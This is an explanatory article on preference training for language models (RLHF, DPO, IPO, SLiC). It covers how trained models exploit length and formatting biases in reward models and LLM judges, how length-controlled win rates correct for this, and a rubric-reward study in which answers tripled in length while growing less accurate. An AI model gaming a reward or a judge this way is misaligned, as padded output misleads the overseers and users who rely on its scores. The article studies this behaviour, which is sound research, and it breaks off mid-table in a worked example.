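# Length exploitation and non-unique optimal policies in training language models on preferences

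## How does training on preference pairs work?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and adjust the model until it favours answers like the better ones. A well-known side effect is that the model writes longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model of 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public collection of conversations. The preferred answers in it average 79.6 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the rejected answers 75.7. The trained model's own answers were about twice as long. Length exploitation is growth in length that raises the reward or a judge's rating without a matching gain in quality. The preferred answers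 in this dataset are only about four tokens longer on average, which does not obviously account for the doubling. Knowing exactly which quantities the labels determine helps explain how training can still produce it.

### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

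$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Seen this way the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over all the answers it could give. Any particular answer of 80 tokens has a minute probability. At an average of 1.25 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm) it comes to $e^{-100}$, which is why the formulas below work with logarithms.

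Training a language model for use as an assistant usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each next token in those answers. The resulting model can answer questions, but its quality is limited by that of the texts it imitates. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out this limit in *SLiC-HF* for summaries scraped from the web. People also find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Developers therefore also use *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt, the preferred $y_w$ and the rejected $y_l$.

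The next stage uses a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the trained policy is meant to stay close to it. Ideally, the reference model generated the answers in the pairs, but with public datasets it often did not. No suitable fine-tuned model was available for the Helpful and Harmless data, so in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) made a substitute by fine-tuning a base model on only the preferred answers.

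To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how labels arise. Nearly all the methods start from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each answer a hidden score, the reward $r$, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two units higher has an 88% chance. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-reward response is preferred.

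The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers commonly shift rewards so that they average zero.

Real preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose people prefer answer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one. The model then requires odds of nine to one for A over C. If people prefer A to C by only three to one, no set of rewards fits, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a fitting reward function exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of three answers. A larger network does not remove the misfit. A dataset with only one pair for each prompt contains no triangles, so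 it cannot contradict the model, but too many reward functions fit it.

### Two-stage RLHF and its single optimum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF, uses the pairs in two steps. First, developers train a *reward model*, a separate network that gives any answer a score. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the labels under Bradley-Terry:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

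averaged over the pairs. Then they freeze the reward model and train the policy to score well on it, without moving too far from the reference model. For one prompt (dropping $x$ from here on) the policy should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

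The second term is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy is from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ is the penalty per nat. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

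The usual algorithm for the second step has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples answers from the current policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability towards those that scored better than expected, with a cap on the size of each update. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning that the samples come from the model being trained. It also needs more memory than the direct method described below. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once for PPO and two for the direct method. One of the four is a critic, a network that estimates how well an answer will turn out. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, list later algorithms, such as RLOO and GRPO, that don't use a critic.

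Whatever the algorithm, the objective itself has a known solution. For a fixed reward it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

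Because of the exponential, small differences in reward have large effects when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds against another by $e$, about 2.7, and an advantage of 1 multiplies them by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. An answer that is 22,000 times less likely than the usual one under the reference model therefore becomes equally likely if the reward model scores it one unit higher, whether or not that score is correct.

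To see that no other policy does as well, take the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Put this into $J$, and the reference model drops out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is optimal when the divergence is zero, which by Gibbs' inequality happens only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

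The optimal policy is unique because $J$ is strictly concave. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and the KL penalty is strictly convex. If two different policies both maximized $J$, the policy halfway between them would have the average of their expected rewards but a penalty strictly smaller than the average of theirs, so it would score higher than both, which is a contradiction. This requires $\beta > 0$, since without the penalty any mixture of equally rewarded best answers would be optimal. The uniqueness applies to policies, meaning distributions over answers. Different network weights can produce the same policy, and a real training run may stop short of the optimum.

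If several policies solve the whole problem equally well, the non-uniqueness must therefore come from the reward. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward does not change the policy, because it multiplies both the numerator and $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$. Changing the reward of an answer that appears in no pair can change the policy. The Bradley-Terry loss does not depend directly on that reward, but $\pi^*$ depends on it through the same exponential as every other reward. In two-stage RLHF, the reward model assigns such answers a reward by generalising from the answers it saw, and training then optimises the policy against that reward.

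### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for $\pi^*$ also makes the separate reward model unnecessary. Their method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, takes the equation for the reward already found above,

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

and puts it into the Bradley-Terry model. The chance that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends on $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z$, and the subtraction removes it:

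$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

This is what makes the method practical, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ by the network being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and asks it to make the recorded labels as probable as possible:

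$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

again averaged over the dataset. The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ is the *implicit reward* of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if less. Rafailov and colleagues show that this form excludes no preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward could express. Of all the rewards that differ only by a constant, it picks the one for which $Z$ equals one.

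Standard DPO is *offline*, meaning it trains on a fixed dataset without sampling from the model. The loss for each pair uses only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two labelled answers under the policy and under the reference model. It no longer contains $Z$, which was the only term that involved all the other answers.

A worked case shows what the four numbers do. Take $\beta = 0.1$, one of the three values that Park and colleagues tried (the others were 0.05 and 0.5). Let the reference model give the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 nats and the rejected answer −90. Before training the policy equals the reference model, both implicit rewards are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. After some training the policy gives the preferred answer −95 and the rejected one −92. Then:

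- the implicit reward of the preferred answer is 0.1 × (−95 + 100) = 0.5;
- the implicit reward of the rejected answer is 0.1 × (−92 + 90) = −0.2;
- the margin between them is 0.7, the predicted chance that the preferred answer wins is $\sigma(0.7) \approx 0.668$, and the loss is $-\log 0.668 \approx 0.403$.

The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for a margin $m$. Here the weight has fallen from 0.05 at the start to about 0.033, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less effect on the update.

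The policy in this example still makes the rejected answer about 20 times as probable as the preferred one ($e^{3}$). The loss depends on how far each answer's log-probability has moved from its starting value, so, as Wills and colleagues stress, the preferred answer can have the higher implicit reward and still be the less likely of the two. It can also become less likely than it was before training. Suppose training had instead moved the preferred answer's log-probability from −100 to −103 and the rejected one's from −90 to −100. The implicit rewards would be −0.3 and −1.0, so the margin would again be 0.7 and the loss 0.403, although both answers would have lost probability. In either case, almost all the probability lies on answers outside the pair, and this pair's loss is the same however the policy spreads that probability among them.

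### IPO and SLiC: the same scheme with another function

The logistic function in DPO comes from the Bradley-Terry model, but log-ratios can replace rewards in other functions too. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat the labels as a classification problem in which the margin $m$ between the two implicit rewards should be positive, and any suitable convex function $f(m)$ can penalise margins that are too small. Two widely studied alternatives to DPO are IPO, which uses a squared function, and SLiC, which uses a hinge function that is zero above a threshold and linear below it.

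| Method | $f(m)$ | Loss at $m=0$ | at $m=0.7$ | at $m=1$ | at $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| IPO (squared) | $(m-1)^2$ | 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| SLiC (hinge) | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's loss stops falling at a margin of one, which at $\beta = 0.1$ means a difference of 10 nats between the two log-ratios. IPO's loss is lowest at that same margin and rises beyond it.

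*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO to address a problem with DPO that arises when one answer always wins. Bradley-Terry can give a probability of exactly one only with an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference model no longer restrains the policy. This is common in small samples, because an answer that 80% of people prefer will often win every comparison when only two or three are recorded. IPO therefore maximises the probability of being preferred, which cannot exceed one, instead of the log-odds, which can grow without limit. Its original target for the difference in log-ratios is $1/(2\beta)$, while the version in the table has $1/\beta$; the two differ only in how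 they scale $\beta$.

SLiC has changed more since its first publication. The original loss, from Zhao and colleagues, compares the raw log-probabilities of the two answers, without a reference model, and adds a supervised term that rewards the policy for keeping a good target answer probable. When they applied it directly to human-labelled pairs, the outputs kept getting longer during training. The version now in general use includes ratios to the reference model's probabilities and drops the supervised term. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the "hinge" setting of the DPO trainer in TRL, an open-source training library, with $\beta = 0.1$.

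Tang and colleagues prove that this whole family of methods is equivalent to two-stage training. A policy that minimises the direct loss is also the optimal KL-penalised policy for a reward function that minimises the corresponding reward-model loss. The theorem does not guarantee that this reward function is unique. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum if the answers in the comparisons come from a distribution that covers everything the reference model could write, but no preference dataset comes close to meeting that condition. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that, with finite data, the losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC are not strictly convex in the policy, and many different policies can reach the same minimum.

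## How much longer do trained models write, and are the longer answers better?

Researchers can't tell from a preference loss how long the trained model's answers will be, so they sample answers and measure their length. They have more trouble telling whether the longer answers are better, because the people and models that judge answers tend to favour long ones.

### Length growth under DPO

Park and colleagues also trained their model, Pythia 2.8B (an open model from 2023), on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with short summaries that people had compared. The preferred summaries average 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, a gap about as small as the one in the Helpful and Harmless conversations. In samples of 256 answers, the trained model's summaries were again about twice as long on average as those in the data. On both datasets, smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers,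 as one would expect, since a smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Doubling the average length takes the model further from the data for summaries than for conversations. Answer lengths in the conversations have a standard deviation of 74 tokens, so twice the average is only about one standard deviation above the average. Summary lengths have a standard deviation of 13.9 tokens, so twice the average is 2.7 standard deviations above it, and few summaries in the data are that long.

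The growth comes early in training. In one run on the conversations, with $\beta = 0.1$, Park and colleagues trained a model for two epochs (two passes through the data) and tested it at intervals by asking GPT-4 to choose between its answers and the dataset's preferred ones. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the answers were almost twice as long as those of the supervised model it started from, and the win rate peaked. With further training, the answers kept getting longer and the model kept moving away from the reference model, but the win rate did not improve. Park and colleagues suspect that the early gain came from GPT-4's bias toward longer answers, and they note that a variant of DPO with a length penalty improved steadily through both epochs. However, a model that quickly learned to include more useful detail could produce a similar early peak.

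Some DPO runs lengthen answers by less than 50%. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares Tülu 2, an open family of assistant models from 2023, before and after DPO. The average answer grew from 204 to 283 words at 7 billion parameters (39%), from 193 to 277 at 13 billion (44%) and from 184 to 267 at 70 billion (45%). The larger models' answers grew at least as much as the smallest model's.

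### Length growth under PPO

Researchers had seen answers grow under PPO before DPO existed, and had mostly treated it as a side effect. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from RLHF depends on it. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO in three settings:

- WebGPT contains long answers to open-ended questions, with labels from human raters.
- Stack contains answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with labels derived from upvotes.
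- RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, with prompts that made one of them worse on purpose, so the labels needed no raters.

The longer answer is the preferred one in 56% of the WebGPT pairs, 60% of the Stack pairs and 63% of the RLCD pairs.

To separate the effect of length from other changes, they sorted the answers from before and after PPO into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each group. If PPO only moved answers from shorter groups to longer ones, the overall average reward would rise while the average within each group stayed the same. The average rise within groups, weighted by the number of answers in each, is therefore the part of the gain that length does not explain. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82, and only 0.02 of that came from rises within groups.

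That WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. In a second run, a KL coefficient three times as large kept the lengths closer together, and the share within groups was 15%. The share on Stack was much higher, at 53%, but the starting model's answers to those questions were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them. The method also attributes to length the effect of any content that comes with it. If long answers earn more reward because they explain more, the comparison within groups leaves that benefit out.

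The reward models' scores correlated strongly with answer length. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. On WebGPT, the reward model picked the preferred answer in 61.5% of test pairs, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and ran PPO with a reward that depends only on length:

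$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of exactly $L$ tokens earns the maximum reward of 1, whatever it contains. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and kept the KL penalty. They compared the results using AlpacaFarm, a panel of simulated raters built on OpenAI models, with 500 test prompts for each setting. The win rates below are against the supervised model that PPO started from.

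| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight samples from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward for length alone reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The last row suggests that the simulated raters were not just counting tokens. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the model trained on the length-only reward won 56% of the time with 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Their explanation is that repetitive padding is improbable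 under the reference model, so the KL penalty pushes the policy to reach the target length with fuller descriptions instead. The experiment reflects badly on the reward models, which added almost nothing to a length target, but it does not show that the added text was worthless.

Answers can also improve without getting longer. In another run, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. PPO with the resulting reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and the simulated raters preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. When the researchers balanced the RLCD data in the same way, the resulting policy's win rate against standard PPO was 44%.

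### The preferences of raters and judges

Human raters choose longer answers more often than not, and model judges favor them more strongly. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports average word counts for several large sets of comparisons. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In about 170,000 verdicts by GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. The gap was smaller, 198 against 175 words, in UltraFeedback, a dataset for which GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that specific criteria reduce the influence of surface features, although the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers.

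These averages do not prove a bias, because a better model may also write more. A cleaner test holds the model fixed and changes only how much it writes. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline that other models are compared against, so by construction it scores 50% against itself. When the researchers told it to be as concise as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. One sentence in the prompt thus moved the score by 41 points, while Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 were a tenth of a point apart.

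Surface features other than length also sway a judge. Zhang and colleagues built pairs of answers that were identical except for one formatting feature, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold type 89.5% of the time. A model that learns to write long, heavily formatted answers can benefit from both the length and the formatting.

### How a length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues proposed a correction that many later papers use. It estimates what the judge would have preferred if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With the baseline fixed, the formula for the chance that a model wins on instruction $x$ is

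$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function $\tanh$ levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. In this term, $\gamma_x$ is the instruction's difficulty, estimated once from all models on the leaderboard, and $\psi$ is the model's sensitivity to it.

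The length-controlled win rate comes from setting the middle term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Take an invented model with $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$, and only two instructions:

- On the first, the instruction term is 0.6 and the model's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation, so the length term is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. The sum is 0.86, which gives a win probability of 70%. Without the length term the sum is 0.1 and the probability 52%.
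- On the second, the instruction term is −0.6 and the answer is longer by half a standard deviation, so the length term is $\tanh(0.5) \approx 0.46$. The sum is −0.64, a probability of 35%. Without the length term it is −1.1, a probability of 25%.

The ordinary win rate is about 52%, the average of 70% and 35%, while the length-controlled win rate is about 39%. The model appears slightly better than the baseline on the first measure and clearly worse on the second.

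On the real leaderboard, the correction reduced the effect of prompting for brevity or detail. GPT-4 Turbo's score now ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, instead of from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction also changed the order of the models. An open Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers averaged 1,388 characters, overtook it by rising from 29.0% to 40.4%. The models that fell furthest in rank were mostly open ones trained with RLHF, which fits the idea that their developers had, knowingly or not, optimised for the judge's preferences. To check the ranking against human opinion, Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena's for 38 models. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07.

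The corrected score still depends on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the length-controlled win rate of a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained to obey length limits varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length requested. Deliberate manipulation can change the score more. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the bad results to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced the predicted rate to 12.2%.

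The method corrects best for verbosity that varies from instruction to instruction, because the regression learns $\phi$ by checking whether a model does better where its answers are relatively long. If a model writes longer than the baseline by nearly the same amount everywhere, the length term is almost constant, and the regression cannot separate its effect from $\theta$. Because $\phi$ is penalized, the regression then tends to attribute the model's wins to its strength.

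### The case for longer answers

A fuller answer is often better, and correcting for length then removes something readers want. Hu and colleagues argue this by splitting an answer's quality into *desirability* and *information mass*. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They assume that quality increases with the sum of the two and estimate information mass with an entropy measure.

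In their tests with GPT-4 as the judge, length alone was not enough to win. An answer pasted three times in a row was three times as long but contained no new information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers deliberately filled with broad, unrelated details also lost. Among answers without such defects, detailed ones beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. On this view, the judge mainly responds to information, and length matters because longer answers usually contain more of it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also treat features such as length as partly informative about quality.

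Hu and colleagues then asked human raters to compare the AlpacaEval baseline with GPT-4's answers under three prompts. In the third prompt, they asked GPT-4 for answers that were relevant and logical as well as detailed.

| Style of answer | Human win rate | GPT-4 judge, raw | GPT-4 judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
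| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate is within about five points of the human one in every row, while the length-controlled rate is off by up to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable. Length control did improve agreement with Chatbot Arena, but Dubois and colleagues were testing how well it ranked 38 different models, while Hu and colleagues tested one model's score under different instructions. The length-controlled rate estimates how a model would do if the answers were equally long, and the human raters did not see answers of equal length. It is useful for ranking models that differ in verbosity, but it is a poor guide to how much people will like a particular answer.

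Agreement with human raters doesn't settle whether longer answers are better either, because length may sway people too. Hu and colleagues tested this indirectly with their own benchmark, AdapAlpaca. It has five sets of GPT-4 baseline answers, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and compares every answer with a baseline from its own band. With these matched baselines, the human win rate fell from 61.6% to 56.0% for detailed answers and from 66.7% to 58.9% for the third style. Matching length therefore removed roughly half of each style's advantage over 50%, and the remaining half cannot be a reward for length alone.

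In one example from the study, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose a long, redundant answer over a shorter one, but the human raters chose the shorter one. GPT-4 and the raters agreed when the competing answer was also long. The value of extra text depends on the question, and an entropy measure doesn't account for what the reader needed to know.

The same benchmark gives the best available estimate of how much DPO improved Tülu 2. In the ordinary AlpacaEval comparison, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7 points for the smallest model, 6.5 for the middle one and 8.3 for the largest. With baselines of matched length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or between two-thirds and five-sixths as large. After DPO, the models wrote about 40% more, and their answers were also better, at least as judged by GPT-4.

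### Reward models in 2026

Developers of reward models have known about length bias for years, and several now choose their training data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on five reward models, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. These problems suit the test because an answer can become much longer and still be correct.

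For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The same model was then asked to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length while keeping the result, and these rewrites averaged 477 words. Each reward model scored the wrong answer against both correct versions. If its scores depend on correctness and not on length, it should rank the short and long correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

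| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer, ordinary length | Prefers the correct answer, verbose version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model showed classic length bias. It could not tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, and seemed to do well when the correct answer was also longer. It would presumably also score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, but the experiment did not include that pairing. The four newer models erred in the opposite direction. AllenAI's model ranked a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one in 44% of cases, compared with 19% when the correct answer was of ordinary length. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection during training.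 Some of the drop in accuracy could instead come from mistakes introduced when a small model rewrote its own solutions at triple length.

The study also shows why a simple correlation between length and reward is a poor test of bias. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark with many kinds of prompts, the rewards from AllenAI's model had a correlation of 0.37 with length. Yet on the mathematics problems, it penalised length more than any of the other models did. Across varied prompts, longer answers may receive higher rewards because they accomplish more, and the correlation does not separate this effect from a bias for or against length itself.

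Evidence that judges still favour fuller answers that are wrong comes from models that judge answers about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by splitting the test pairs in two and subtracting:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the correct answer is longer} - \text{accuracy when it is shorter}$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first group and 55% in the second has a length bias of 25 points. The paper applies the same subtraction to informativeness, which often goes with length. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of the pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time overall. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Suppose a judge scored 65% before and 55% after. It would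 have to be right on about 83% of the pairs where the more informative answer is correct and only 27% of those where it is not. Such a judge mostly picks the more informative answer, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this when more informative answers are usually right.

### Longer answers under rubric rewards

Some recent training replaces the single score of a reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, the verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets. Answers can still grow much longer under this reward, although explicit criteria might be expected to leave less room for length exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, on medical and scientific questions with the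 reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. The average answer to the medical questions nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The content of the rubrics may explain why. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a list of at least three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted material carried 8.6%. An added sentence therefore has many more ways to earn credit than to lose it. Over training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, longer answers tended to score higher on the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but the score on the other criteria was unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations and that they did not retrain with a different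 balance of criteria.

To find out whether the longer answers were better, they asked three strong models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to compare the model before and after training. With the rubric in hand, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as follows:

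- completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63;
- factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00;
- relevance fell from 5.91 to 4.82;
- conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80;
- overall quality fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

These results come from the run with the more accurate of two verifiers, which agreed with the three-judge panel on 92% of criteria. With a weaker and cheaper verifier, overall quality fell about twice as much. Checking the rubric more accurately therefore reduced the drop in quality, but it could not add criteria missing from the rubric.

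The verdict against the longer answers depends partly on the judges' instructions. The researchers told the judges without the rubric to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Judges asked only which answer they preferred might have rated the longer answers higher, since model judges on AlpacaEval have tended to favor length. But whatever the judges preferred, the answers contained more factual claims as they grew, and more wrong ones. The proportion of wrong claims was almost unrelated to the rubric score, so the trained model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

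The result was milder on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics that put 22.5% of their weight on errors and unwanted content. The same training made answers 1.7 times as long, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the judges without a rubric lowered their overall rating by only 0.24 points. The HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so the longer answers were better by the physicians' criteria, although the judges rated them less accurate and less concise.

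## Why do many policies fit the same preference data equally well?

The DPO loss depends only on the answers that appear in the preference pairs, and nearly every answer a model could write appears in none of them. Many policies can therefore have the same loss while assigning different probabilities to the other answers.

### Three answers and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one short, one medium and one long. The reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and $\beta = 0.1$. Raters have compared the short and medium answers many times and chosen the medium one 55% of the time. Nobody has compared the long answer with either.

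The reference probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the margin between medium and short is $m = 0.1 \log \frac{\pi(\text{medium})}{\pi(\text{short})}$. The average DPO loss over the comparisons is

$$-0.55 \log \sigma(m) - 0.45 \log \sigma(-m)$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance $\sigma(m)$ equals the observed 55%, which happens at $m = \log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. The log of the probability ratio must then be about 2, which makes the medium answer about 7.4 times as probable as the short one. The probability of the long answer does not appear in the loss. Policies A and B below both reach the minimum.

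| | Short | Medium | Long | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.693 |
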